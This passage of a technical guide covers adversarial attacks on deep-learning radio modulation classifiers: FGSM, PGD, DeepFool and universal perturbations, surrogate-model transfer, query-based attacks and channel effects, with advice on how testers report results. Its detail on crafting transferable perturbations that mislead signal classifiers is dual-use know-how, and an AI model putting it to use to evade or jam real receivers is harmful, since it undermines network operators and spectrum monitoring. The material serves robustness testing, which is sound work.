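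The advantage over noise also depends on the accuracy at which the tester measures it, so a figure in decibels means little unless the tester also states that accuracy. Ke and Wang's figures for VT-CNN2 give FGSM a 24 dB advantage over white noise, but they took both readings where accuracy stopped falling.

### FGSM, PGD and DeepFool compared

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler ran all three attacks on VT-CNN2, using 45% of RML2016.10a for testing. They fixed $\varepsilon$ at values from 0.00025 to 0.005 and plotted accuracy against SNR. Comparing their results with others requires converting these values to power ratios.

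They measured a PSR of −10 dB at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.002. FGSM's power is $2\varepsilon^2$, so the stored windows must have an average power of about 0.00008 per I/Q pair. This is roughly a hundredth of the 1/128 that follows from the unit-energy scaling O'Shea and West describe. It fits windows in which the 128 magnitudes add up to 1, rather than their squares. A tester who relied on the published description would make the perturbation 20 dB too strong. At the measured scale, the values of $\varepsilon$ correspond to these ratios:

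| $\varepsilon$ | FGSM power relative to the window |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | −28 dB |
| 0.0005 | −22 dB |
| 0.001 | −16 dB |
| 0.0025 | −8 dB |
| 0.005 | −2 dB |

With the weakest perturbations, PGD and FGSM did about equal damage. PGD's lead grew until $\varepsilon$ reached 0.001 and then shrank. The small gap at low $\varepsilon$ is expected because the loss function is nearly linear over very short distances, so a single step is already close to the best perturbation. At high $\varepsilon$, both attacks leave little accuracy to lose. One-step and iterative attacks are therefore best compared in the middle of the range. When PGD's step size was close to the limit of 0.0025, the second iteration made a visible difference, but the gains were small after a few more. Some of these PGD tests used steps larger than the limit, so PGD's true lead may be bigger.

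DeepFool reduced accuracy from about 80% to 17.3% at an SNR of 16 dB, with an average PSR of −15.7 dB. It reduced accuracy more than FGSM or PGD did at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, which gives FGSM almost the same average power. But FGSM uses the same power on every window, while DeepFool uses little on windows that are easy to make the classifier mislabel and more on the others.

The same researchers published exact figures for several FGSM powers on a different task, distinguishing Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. Without an attack, their recurrent network was right about 91% of the time at an SNR of 15 dB.

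| PSR | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| −24.1 dB | 62.0% |
| −18.1 dB | 44.5% |
| −14.6 dB | 28.7% |
| −12.1 dB | 12.8% |
| −10.2 dB | 11.0% |

FGSM pushed the network's accuracy below the 33% expected from random guessing among three protocols somewhere between −18 and −15 dB. Beyond −12 dB, extra power reduced accuracy very little further. A convolutional network for the same task was more accurate without an attack, at 97%, but became the least accurate of the four networks tested once the perturbation was stronger than about −18 dB, so a tester can't infer robustness from accuracy on clean signals.

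### Published figures side by side

The following results are the closest to being comparable. "Plotted only" means that the study shows the value as a curve without stating it.

| Study | Signals | Classifier | Attack | SNR | PSR | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | RML2016.10a | VT-CNN2 | Bisection search | 10 dB | −10 dB | Plotted only | 0% |
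| Flowers and colleagues | Four digital modulations; trained on RML2016.10a | VT-CNN2, longer filters | FGSM | Almost no noise | −10 dB | Plotted only | Below 9% |
| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler | RML2016.10a | VT-CNN2 | FGSM | 18 dB, then more noise added at 10 dB | −10 dB | Plotted only | About 40% |
| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler | RML2016.10a | VT-CNN2 | DeepFool | 16 dB | −15.7 dB | About 80% | 17.3% |
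| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler | Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G | Recurrent network | FGSM | 15 dB | −12.1 dB | About 91% | 12.8% |
| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler | Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G | Recurrent network | DeepFool | 15 dB | −12.1 dB | About 91% | 8.1% |

At a PSR of −10 dB, the three attacks reduced accuracy to 0%, less than 9% and about 40% on nearly the same network. The bisection search is a stronger attack than FGSM, which explains some of the spread. But the other two results both come from FGSM, and the most obvious difference between them is that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler added noise after computing the perturbation.

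### Newer classifiers

Figures for newer networks without a defence are scarce, because recent studies mostly attack a classifier to test a defence. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) does report results for an undefended network. This convolutional network includes residual blocks, in which a shortcut carries the input past some of the layers. It distinguishes six signal types, including 16PSK, a 32-point QAM and OFDM, which sends data on many narrow carriers at once. On windows of 1,024 I/Q pairs at high SNR, its accuracy was 100%. PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 reduced this to about 33%, twice the 17% expected from guessing.

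The paper reports no perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), only that the values were normalised. If the average power is 1, the perturbation is at least 17 dB below the signal. If each window was instead scaled so that its largest magnitude is 1, the perturbation could be only 7 dB below an OFDM signal, whose peak power can be ten times its average. That difference is large enough to change whether the network counts as unusually robust or unusually fragile.

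Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also describe a setting where direct access is fairly plausible. In Open-RAN, mobile networks are built from several vendors' components. An attacker could alter I/Q samples as they travel between these components or while they are in storage, without controlling the receiver. The attacker could also replace the samples altogether, so a weak perturbation is useful only if someone checks the data.

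Liu and colleagues attacked a network with six residual blocks that distinguishes the 24 modulations of RML2018.01a. They tested only at an SNR of 10 dB, gave the attack's strength as an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 to 0.2 without a PSR, and reported accuracy under attack only with a defence in place. We can't tell from their results how the loss depends on SNR or how much the attack damages the unprotected network. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the fast gradient method, PGD and the basic iterative method to a transformer and, like the other studies, uses white-box attacks as a worst-case benchmark for a defence.

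Attacks on networks that identify individual transmitters by small hardware imperfections suggest how little power an attack can need. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), white-box tests that included PGD perturbations at a PSR of −30 dB reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. PGD was more effective than FGSM. These networks have to respond to very fine detail, so modulation classifiers may be harder to mislead.

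### Why studies seem to disagree about SNR

Some results suggest that attacks work best on noisy signals, and others suggest that noise protects the classifier. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant as the SNR changes. A tester can fix the perturbation's power relative to the noise, to the signal, or to the whole window, which contains both:

| SNR | PSR if the PNR is fixed at −10 dB | PNR if the PSR is fixed at −20 dB | PSR if the power is fixed at −20 dB relative to the window |
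|---|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | −28 dB | −2 dB | −19.9 dB |
| 10 dB | −20 dB | −10 dB | −19.6 dB |
| 0 dB | −10 dB | −20 dB | −17.0 dB |
| −10 dB | 0 dB | −30 dB | −9.6 dB |

At a fixed PNR, heavy losses at low SNR are partly due to a much stronger attack.

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) derives the effect for stored windows, which already contain noise. The window's power divided by the noise power is SNR + 1, with the SNR as a plain ratio. If $\|x\|_2$ is the norm of the stored window, the perturbation's permitted norm is

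$$\|r\|_2=\sqrt{\frac{\text{PNR}\times\|x\|_2^2}{\text{SNR}+1}}$$

The permitted norm therefore grows as the SNR falls, even between windows of equal total power.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used a fixed $\varepsilon$ on RML2016.10a. The stored windows have similar total power at every SNR, so this nearly fixes the perturbation's power relative to that total. The PSR then stays almost constant at high SNR but rises steeply once the noise is stronger than the signal.

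A fixed PSR gives the fairest comparison between SNRs, but it doesn't make the attack equally difficult at each one. The classifier's scores for the right and wrong modulations are usually closer together on noisy windows, so a smaller perturbation can reverse their order. There is also less accuracy to lose at low SNR. A drop from 80% to 40% is 40 percentage points and a drop from 20% to 10% is only 10, but both remove half of the correct answers.

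These effects apply if the noise was already in the window when the attacker computed the gradient. An attacker with direct access tailors the perturbation to that exact noise. The effects may differ for noise that arrives afterwards, because the attacker could not take it into account.

### Noise added after the perturbation

Flowers and colleagues tested this on individual windows. They computed an FGSM perturbation for a BPSK window at a PSR of −10 dB, which caused the classifier to misidentify the modulation. They then added Gaussian noise at varying strengths, with 1,000 random draws at each level, and recorded the difference in logits, which is positive when the classification is correct.

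At an $E_s/N_0$ of 17 dB, the noise had about a fifth of the perturbation's nominal power, and at least a quarter of the noise draws restored the correct label. At 13 dB, the noise had about half the perturbation's nominal power. The average difference was then positive, so the classifier recovered the BPSK label on average, though some draws could still produce a wrong label.

This result also depends on how $E_s/N_0$ is defined. Under the usual definition, the noise at 13 dB would have about four times the perturbation's power, not half. The recovery occurs under either definition, but the amount of noise it requires is uncertain.

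For a QPSK window, the classifier's scores became more variable over the same range of noise, but the average scores never again favored the correct label. The 8PSK and QAM16 windows did not show the effect at all.

The BPSK recovery can't happen in a linear classifier. If every score is a weighted sum of the input values, noise with an average of zero leaves each average score unchanged. It can raise the average of the highest wrong score but not lower it, because a different wrong score can be the highest in each noise draw. The average difference between the correct score and the highest wrong score would therefore stay the same or get worse. It improved, so the classifier's scores must be nonlinear near the perturbed window. The perturbation seems to have moved the signal into a small region that the classifier gets wrong, and the noise seems to have moved it out again. Another possible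 reason is that the network was trained on noisy windows, so a little noise makes an almost noise-free signal more like the training data.

Flowers and colleagues then ran ten thousand trials at each noise level, adding the perturbation before the noise. At a PSR of −8 dB, the classifier misidentified BPSK nearly every time at high SNR, but was right about 20% of the time at an $E_s/N_0$ of 10 dB. Reducing accuracy to zero more generally took a PSR of −4 dB, or 2.5 times the power. Accuracy also recovered with more noise for 8PSK, though by less, but not for QPSK. Weak attacks on QAM16 also became less effective as noise increased, but the classifier was slightly better at recognising QAM16 around 10 dB even without an attack, so the cause is unclear.

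Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler took windows with an SNR label of 18 dB from across RML2016.10a, computed FGSM perturbations and then added noise to represent the path from the attacker to the receiver. The 40% accuracy in the table comes from this test, with the new noise and the perturbation each 10 dB below the received signal. The BPSK result suggests that the added noise helped the classifier, although it could also have harmed it by obscuring the signal.

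Stronger noise makes it harder to isolate the perturbation's effect on accuracy. When the added noise was as strong as the signal and the perturbation was 5 dB weaker, the modulation and protocol classifiers were both about 20% accurate. The noise alone had already reduced the protocol classifier's accuracy from 91% to around 70%, so the perturbation caused a further drop of roughly 50 points.

To separate these effects, a tester can compute each perturbation once and classify the perturbed window twice, first as it is and then with fresh noise added. The first result gives the worst case for direct access. Repeating the second test with many noise draws shows how easily noise disrupts the perturbation, and classifying the same noisy windows without the perturbation shows how much of the accuracy loss is due to noise.

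### Differences between modulations

Flowers and colleagues attacked two windows with increasing power. The classifier misclassified the QAM16 window once the PSR reached about −30 dB and the BPSK window once it reached about −15 dB, so the BPSK window withstood about 30 times as much power. Ke and Wang found a matching gap on a whole test set, which suggests that the two windows were typical.

Averaging accuracy over modulations can hide large differences between them. At a PSR of −20 dB, an attack may make the classifier mislabel almost all QAM16 windows but hardly any BPSK windows, and the average of around 50% would be far from the accuracy on either. Separate curves for each modulation show these differences, and a table of true against predicted labels shows which mistakes the attack causes.

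More power did not always make the attack on QAM16 more successful. At the highest power, the classifier scored QAM64 only slightly above the correct label, whereas some weaker perturbations had put a wrong label ahead by a wider margin. An accuracy curve can rise again as power increases because FGSM's single step can overshoot. Since an attacker can use less power than the limit allows, the tester should count an attack on a window as successful at a given limit if any tested power up to that limit changes the window's label, which also prevents the curve from rising.

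Flowers and colleagues found that both of their windows stayed within the linear family, and they suggest from this that the classifier had learned the main families of modulation. A later example from Dong and colleagues contradicts this. Under attack, the classifier labels a wideband FM signal as 64QAM, even though FGSM, the basic iterative method and Carlini–Wagner leave the signal's amplitude almost unchanged. FM has a constant amplitude and 64QAM uses nine amplitudes, so an engineer looking at the waveform would probably rule out 64QAM at once. The network evidently did not rely on this difference. One signal can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that an attack can change the predicted family without making the waveform resemble the new one.

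### Longer windows help until someone attacks

A longer window contains more symbols for the classifier to use. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of the same network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 I/Q pairs, using five digital modulations with an $E_s/N_0$ between 0 and 20 dB. Without an attack, longer windows gave higher accuracy at every noise level.

Under FGSM, the 512-pair network was the most accurate until the PSR rose above −55 dB, when the 256-pair network became more accurate. Above −15 dB, the order was reversed, with the 128-pair network the most accurate and the 512-pair network the least.

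Flowers and colleagues had expected this because a longer window contains more of the perturbation's energy. But it also contains proportionally more of the signal's energy, so energy alone can't explain the reversal. A longer window favors FGSM over random noise because every value of the FGSM perturbation pushes in the harmful direction, while random shifts partly cancel. If the loss is about equally sensitive to all $2N$ values in a window of $N$ pairs, FGSM raises it $\sqrt{2N}$ times as much as random shifts of the same size. This factor is 16 for 128 pairs and 32 for 512, so the longer window doubles FGSM's advantage, which is equivalent to 6 dB of power. But a network may become less sensitive to each value as its window grows, which would reduce the effect.

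The evidence for the reversal is strongest above −15 dB, where the order reverses completely, although it comes from one network of each length. A perturbation at −55 dB has about three millionths of the signal's power and can't change many labels, so the 256-pair and 512-pair networks must have been almost equally accurate there, and differences in training could have decided which was more accurate.

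Window length also complicates comparisons between datasets. RML2018.01a and the signals of Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic have 1,024 I/Q pairs per window, eight times as many as RML2016.10a. If a classifier for these longer windows loses more accuracy than VT-CNN2 at the same PSR, the cause may be the window length rather than the network's design. To compare designs, the tester should train and attack the networks on windows of the same length.

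### How to report a result

Readers need the accuracy without an attack at each SNR, measured on the same windows as the accuracy under attack. A classifier that is right 30% of the time under attack has lost most of its accuracy if it started at 90% and almost none if it started at 32%. Also reporting the share of originally correct windows that the classifier gets wrong under attack makes results at different SNRs easier to compare.

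Each SNR needs its own curve of accuracy against PSR, because an average across SNRs can understate the loss. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 80% to 40% at half of the SNR levels and leaves it at 10% at the other half, where the signals are barely recognisable. The average falls from 45% to 25%, a loss of 20 points, although the attack removed 40 points at the SNRs where the classifier was useful. The PNR can appear as a second scale on the same plot, and the caption should state whether the noise was present before the attack or added afterwards.

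The Gaussian-noise control shows how much of the loss is due to power alone. The tester adds random noise to each clean window at the same measured power as the perturbation and averages the results over several draws. Sadeghi and Larsson compared their universal perturbation with Gaussian noise that had the same power as the perturbation and the same mean as the data. A stricter control keeps FGSM's step of $\varepsilon$ but chooses each sign at random. Its changes have the same magnitude as FGSM's, and therefore the same power, so any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the signs.

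The tester can also check the Gaussian control against the classifier's ordinary accuracy curve. Adding noise at a given PSR lowers the SNR to

$$\text{SNR}_\text{new}=-10\log_{10}\left(10^{-\text{SNR}/10}+10^{\text{PSR}/10}\right)$$

with all ratios in decibels. At an SNR of 18 dB, noise at a PSR of −10 dB brings the SNR down to 9.4 dB. The control should therefore score about as well as the classifier normally does between 8 and 10 dB. If it scores far worse, the tester has probably miscalculated the noise power or used SNR labels that are wrong. The same formula explains why weak noise is so harmless: at a PNR of −10 dB, it lowers the SNR by only 0.4 dB.

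The number of test windows limits how small a difference the tester can detect. Half of RML2016.10a provides 5,500 windows at each SNR. If the windows are independent, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a single modulation at one SNR, with only 500 windows, the margin is 4.4 points. Successive windows in the dataset overlap by half, according to Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, so the real margins are wider. Retraining the classifier with several random seeds would show how much of a difference between two networks is due to chance in training, which a larger test set can't reveal.

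## Testing an attacker who lacks the model or the exact signal

An attacker outside the receiver rarely has the classifier's weights or the exact signal window it is about to classify. Without the weights, the attacker can compute perturbations on a surrogate model. Without the window, the attacker can use a universal perturbation, which doesn't depend on it. A tester can withhold the weights and the window one at a time and measure how much of the accuracy loss remains.

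### How a perturbation transfers

A perturbation transfers if it also misleads a network other than the one the attacker used to compute it. The linear approximation gives an idea of what this costs. Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's input gradient for a window, $g_t$ the real classifier's gradient for the same window, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. A step of norm $p$ along $g_s$ raises the real classifier's loss by about

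$$p\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\varphi$$

The cosine between the perturbation and the target classifier's loss gradient is 1 for a white-box attacker. If it is 0.5, the attacker needs twice the amplitude, or 6 dB more power, for the same rise in loss. A random direction among 256 values typically has a cosine of about 1/16 and needs 24 dB more power, so even a poorly aligned surrogate is much better than noise. The tester has both networks and can measure the cosine directly.

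The attacker also needs labelled windows to train the surrogate. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) describes a surrogate trained on 10% of the test examples in RML2016.10a. The researchers attacked it with Carlini–Wagner and tested the successful adversarial examples on a convolutional and a recurrent classifier. Both became clearly less accurate. But the surrogate's training data came from the same simulation as the classifiers' training data, and an outsider would seldom have data that matched so closely.

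### Five levels of knowledge

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested five attackers, each with a different gap in their knowledge:

- **Random seed:** the surrogate has the classifier's exact design, but its training started from different random weights.
- **Filter numbers:** the surrogate has the same types of layer in the same order, but the sizes of the first two are swapped.
- **Layers:** the surrogate has one layer fewer.
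- **Network type:** the surrogate is convolutional and the classifier recurrent, or the reverse.
- **Training data:** the surrogate learned from the signals as the attacker's own receiver picked them up.

*Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification* (Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, gives figures for all five. The figures are for a recurrent classifier that distinguishes Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, attacked with FGSM perturbations that reach it unchanged.

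| What the attacker lacks | Accuracy at PSR −24.1 dB | At −14.6 dB | At −10.2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 62.0% | 28.7% | 10.8% |
| Random seed | 63.5% | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| Filter numbers | 84.2% | 49.8% | 21.4% |
| Layers | 82.7% | 48.5% | 19.8% |
| Network type | 83.8% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| Training data | 86.0% | 47.0% | 33.2% |
| Everything (random noise) | 91.7% | 91.4% | 90.5% |

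How much a gap matters depends on the perturbation's power. At −24.1 dB, every gap except the seed removes at least 70% of the white-box attack's effect. At −10.2 dB, an attacker with the wrong filter numbers keeps 87% of the effect, and one with the wrong network type keeps 60%. Interpolating between the white-box figures gives a power penalty for each gap: 1 to 2 dB for the seed, 3 to 5 dB for the filter numbers or layers, 4 to 5 dB for the training data, and 7 to 8 dB for the network type. In the linear approximation, the network-type penalty corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4. Each row comes from a single surrogate, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

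The training-data attacker had an easier task than the name suggests because both receivers picked up the same transmissions at the same SNR, and only the noise differed. A real attacker's radio path would also have its own echoes and frequency errors. But the formula takes the gradient at the attacker's noisy copy of the window, so the row seems to combine a different surrogate with an inexact signal. This may be why its penalty is larger than the seed row's.

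For modulation, the two papers plot only the FGSM results. With VT-CNN2 as the classifier and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ (a PSR of about −16 dB), the attack was hardly weaker when the attacker's model had the wrong seed or number of filters. It was noticeably weaker when the model had the wrong layers or network type, but still did more damage than noise. PGD followed the same pattern. Neither paper shows modulation results for the training-data case.

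### Why the strongest attack can transfer worst

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler give exact figures for modulation classification only for DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes. The modulation results are for VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 16 dB, where its accuracy was about 80% without an attack.

| What the attacker lacks | FGSM, protocols (PSR −12.1 dB) | DeepFool, protocols (PSR) | DeepFool, modulations (PSR) |
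|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 8.1% (−12.1 dB) | 17.3% (−15.7 dB) |
| Random seed | 19.7% | 38.4% (−11.2 dB) | 43.7% (−15.7 dB) |
| Filter numbers | 34.8% | 61.9% (−11.4 dB) | 46.6% (−13.2 dB) |
| Layers | 35.6% | 58.0% (−10.2 dB) | 47.2% (−8.3 dB) |
| Network type | 48.4% | 77.0% (−20.0 dB) | 63.2% (−14.6 dB) |

DeepFool lowered accuracy more than FGSM when the attacker had full knowledge, but less when the attacker's knowledge was incomplete in any way. On VT-CNN2, using a surrogate that differed only in its random seed raised accuracy under DeepFool from 17% to 44% at the same perturbation power. DeepFool's perturbation ends just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, so it may not cross the real classifier's boundary, which is in a slightly different place. Accuracy was 77% when the surrogate was the wrong type of network, but that figure exaggerates DeepFool's weakness because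 its perturbation was 8 dB weaker than FGSM's.

An attacker can allow for this by pushing further past the boundary. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the setting $\kappa$ is the margin by which the wrong label's score must lead before the attack stops. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, computed such perturbations on VT-CNN2 and tried them on other classifiers. For networks whose input was the signal's frequency spectrum, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 10 cut accuracy from 40% to 13% on a classifier retrained on noisy signals, while the surrogate's own accuracy stayed at 12%. The larger margin probably also took more power, but they don't report how much.

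With I/Q input, raising $\kappa$ had the opposite effect. The accuracy of VT-CNN2, the surrogate used to compute the attack, rose from 16.5% at $\kappa=0$ to 94.1% at $\kappa=50$, so the attack failed even on the surrogate. High accuracy on other classifiers at $\kappa=50$ is therefore no evidence that they resist transfer. A tester should always report the surrogate's accuracy next to the target's.

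### Transfer between different kinds of network

Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested every pairing of five networks on RML2016.10a, using their band-limited iterative attack with a limit of 0.1 on each value. Accuracy averaged over all SNRs was 5 to 14% when the perturbation was computed on the target network and 26 to 41% when it was computed on another one. The lowest transferred figure was 26.2%, for perturbations computed on ResNet-50 and tested on ResNet-18, which is from the same family. Surrogates from other families left ResNet-18 at 32 to 35%. Perturbations computed on ResNet-18 left ResNet-50 at 35.4%, compared with 38 to 40% for surrogates from other families. The surrogate from the same family did the most damage in both cases, but only by about 6 and 3 points.

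Sahay and colleagues found much weaker transfer on four modulations from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 18 dB. They computed perturbations with the basic iterative method on a fully connected, a convolutional or a recurrent network, then tested them on a network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers. The perturbations had almost no effect when they were no stronger than the noise, which at this SNR means a PSR of −18 dB or less. Missing knowledge also weakened the attack most in this range in the protocol tests. The four modulations were also easy to tell apart. The convolutional network was 99% accurate without an attack, which suggests that most windows were far from any decision boundary.

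An attack's effect also depends on the form of the classifier's input. At a PSR of −13 dB, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network that reads I/Q samples to 39.1%, but the same attack left a network of the same design that reads the frequency spectrum at 89.5%. Converting a window to its spectrum loses no information and keeps the perturbation's relative power, so the two networks must have learned to rely on different features. Using the spectrum as input doesn't always protect the classifier. On four modulations from RML2018.01a, an iterative attack computed on spectra left the spectrum network at 59.9% accuracy and the I/Q network at 64.0% at a PNR of 5 dB.

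More recent evidence mostly favours the attacker. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, perturbations from two surrogate transformers, with about 103,000 and 802,000 parameters, transferred well to a third transformer. This is an easy case because all three networks belong to the same family. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) reports transfer across families, in systems where neural networks transmit and receive. A perturbation computed on a fully connected network harmed a convolutional receiver at least as much as it harmed receivers closer to the original design. Those networks decode messages rather than classify modulations, so the result may not apply to modulation classifiers.

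Attackers can improve transfer by using several surrogates. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained each of four network designs with three optimisers. Their attack repeatedly picks four of these networks, takes 50 steps against the average output of three, and then takes one step against the fourth, which stands in for an unknown classifier. It runs 15 rounds, or 765 steps, per window. The resulting perturbations transferred better than PGD's, but the single-surrogate version lost more effectiveness when transferred than any other method they tested.

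### Learning from the classifier's answers

Attackers who can observe the classifier's outputs can use them as training labels for a surrogate model. They can also estimate the gradient without a surrogate by slightly changing each input value in turn and recording how the output probabilities change. For a window of 256 values, this takes 257 queries per gradient, or 2,570 for ten steps of PGD. If the classifier returns only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change it, and the attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error.

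Querying a classifier by radio is hard. Zhang, Fu and colleagues note that the attacker must repeatedly send test signals and watch the target's behaviour, often with a limited number of tests. The attacker can infer a reactive jammer's classification from when it starts to transmit, but gets no such feedback from a passive eavesdropper. The noise also differs from query to query, which can hide the tiny differences needed to estimate a gradient. Zhang, Fu and colleagues credit Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) with a black-box attack on modulation classifiers that needs far fewer queries and transfers better. Testers who use a query-based attack should state how many queries it used and whether each one returned probabilities or only a label.

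### One perturbation for every signal

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, discovered that a single small perturbation can make an image classifier mislabel most natural images, and that it often works on other networks too. Their method is slow because every pass requires a separate adversarial perturbation for each sample input. Sadeghi and Larsson replaced it with a calculation based on principal components:

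1. Take $N$ sample windows with their labels, compute the input gradient for each, and scale every gradient to a norm of 1.
2. Stack the scaled gradients $n_1,\dots,n_N$ as the rows of a matrix $X$, which has 256 columns for RML2016.10a.
3. Decompose the matrix as $X=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ and take the first column of $V$, called $v_1$. This is the first principal component.
4. Multiply $v_1$ by the maximum permitted norm.

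The vector $v_1$ is the direction of length 1 that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(n_i^{\mathsf T}v)^2$$

so it is the direction that the gradients have most in common. Because the terms are squared, gradients that point in opposite directions reinforce each other instead of cancelling. This is useful for BPSK or QPSK, where a signal and its negative are equally likely and a good classifier gives both the same label. Their gradients are then opposite, and a plain average would come out close to zero.

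The squares also don't determine the sign of $v_1$. If three gradients are (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0), the first principal component can be either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Using (1, 0) raises the linearised loss on two windows and lowers it on the third, while (−1, 0) does the reverse. The published algorithm doesn't specify which to use, so a tester should try both on the sample windows and keep the more damaging one.

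At a PSR of −10 dB, this perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half, lowering it more than the earlier universal method did and much more than Gaussian noise of the same power. Sadeghi and Larsson's own window-specific attack reduced accuracy to zero at that PSR when the SNR was 10 dB, so not knowing the signal makes the attack considerably less effective. Calculating the perturbation from 50 sample windows took 0.3 seconds at every power level. The earlier method took 20.5 seconds at a PSR of −10 dB and 30.5 seconds at −20 dB.

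*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) later extended the method to fading channels. Owfi and colleagues test a defence against attacks that include a principal-component attack, which they describe as finding the principal direction of the data's variance. Taken literally, that direction would depend only on the signals and not on the classifier, so testers should check that their code stacks gradients rather than signals.

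A transmitter that hides its own modulation already knows the scheme, so it needs only one perturbation, or one set, per scheme. Zhang, Fu and colleagues train a network to generate these class-universal perturbations from random noise and a modulation label. The trained network can generate a library of perturbations in advance, and the transmitter can then add one to its signal without computing gradients. In simulation, these perturbations degraded classification more than a universal perturbation did, but less than FGSM or PGD computed for each window. Training backpropagates gradients through the target classifier, so the attacker still needs its weights or a good surrogate.

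### The dispute over shifts

A universal perturbation would be much easier to use if it didn't have to line up with the classifier's windows. To test whether it does, Sadeghi and Larsson computed one on a fully connected surrogate and applied it to VT-CNN2 after a random circular shift, which moves samples pushed off the end back to the beginning. It was nearly as damaging as an unshifted perturbation computed on VT-CNN2 itself.

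Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler object that this invariance holds only for shifts by whole windows. However, they tested FGSM perturbations computed for individual windows, not a universal perturbation.

Those perturbations were very sensitive to timing. On RML2016.10a windows at 18 dB, a shift of a few samples greatly weakened the attack, and shifts beyond ten samples, little more than one symbol, hardly weakened it further. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, an FGSM perturbation shifted by more than ten samples was about as harmful as noise of the same power. Stronger perturbations kept more of their advantage over noise. A shift of one whole window weakened the attack as much as a shift of any larger number of windows, because the dataset's windows are in random order.

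For universal perturbations, the existing evidence favours Sadeghi and Larsson. An emitter that doesn't know where the windows begin can transmit its perturbation in a continuous loop. Every window of the same length then contains the whole perturbation, circularly shifted by an arbitrary amount. Sadeghi and Larsson's random shifts therefore included the fractions of a window that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler consider. A possible reason for the result is that the energy of universal perturbations is concentrated at certain frequencies, as Zhang, Fu and colleagues found. Shifting a pure tone changes only its phase, and a classifier trained on signals with arbitrary phases may respond to the shifted tone in much the same way.

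Sadeghi and Larsson changed the surrogate and the shift together, so the separate effect of each is unknown, though both are probably small because the combined loss was small. The loop also has to match the length of the classifier's window, which an outsider may not know. Circular shifts move the perturbation by whole samples, whereas a real offset can fall between two samples. A tester could settle most of this by computing one universal perturbation on the classifier itself, applying it at all 128 offsets and plotting the accuracy at each. Repeating the test with a surrogate would isolate the effect of not knowing the model.

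### Which results to treat as realistic

A separate emitter that cannot predict the signal would realistically use a universal perturbation, computed on a surrogate model and applied at random offsets. Sadeghi and Larsson's combined test is the closest published match, but it leaves out the radio path. Shifted FGSM represents an emitter that reacts to a signal it has just overheard, and at low power this attack is about as effective as transmitting noise.

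A transmitter hiding its own modulation knows the signal and its label but not the classifier. Realistically, it would have to compute FGSM or PGD perturbations on a surrogate with a different design and different training data. Each of the five scenarios changes only one thing, so their figures probably overstate what such a transmitter could achieve. The result for a surrogate that differs only in its random seed is realistic only if the classifier's design and training data have leaked. DeepFool's transfer figures are a poor basis for judging a classifier safe, because FGSM usually transfers better.

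The choice of surrogate can change the result. In Zhang, Fu and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 26% to 35% depending on which other network supplied the perturbation. An attacker who gets no feedback can't tell which surrogate works best, so the tester should try several and report the average accuracy as the realistic figure and the lowest as the worst case for transfer.

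## Accounting for the radio channel, timing and frequency errors

A perturbation that works at the classifier's input can fail when transmitted over the air. The channel weakens it and shifts its phase, it may arrive early or late, and small frequency errors make its phase drift relative to the signal's. A tester can add these effects to a simulation one at a time. Experiments with real transmitters are rarer and have covered only mild conditions.

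### The signal at the receiver

Let $s_k$, $r_k$ and $n_k$ be the $k$-th samples of the transmitted signal, the perturbation and the noise, each written as a complex number $I+jQ$. For a separate emitter, Kim and colleagues model the received sample as

$$y_k = h_{t,k}\,s_k + h_{a,k}\,r_k + n_k$$

The coefficient $h_{t,k}$ describes the path from the transmitter, and $h_{a,k}$ describes the path from the attacker. The magnitude of each coefficient scales the signal's amplitude, and its angle shifts the phase. When a transmitter perturbs its own signal, the two coefficients are equal.

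This model assumes that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the signal. It also omits echoes long enough to mix one sample with the next. Modeling them would require a full matrix for each path.

### How a quarter turn disarms a perturbation

Take a single sample and write its gradient as a complex number $g$, with the I entry as the real part and the Q entry as the imaginary part. A perturbation $r$ that passes through a channel $h$ changes the loss by about

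$$\operatorname{Re}(g^{*}h\,r)$$

where the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part.

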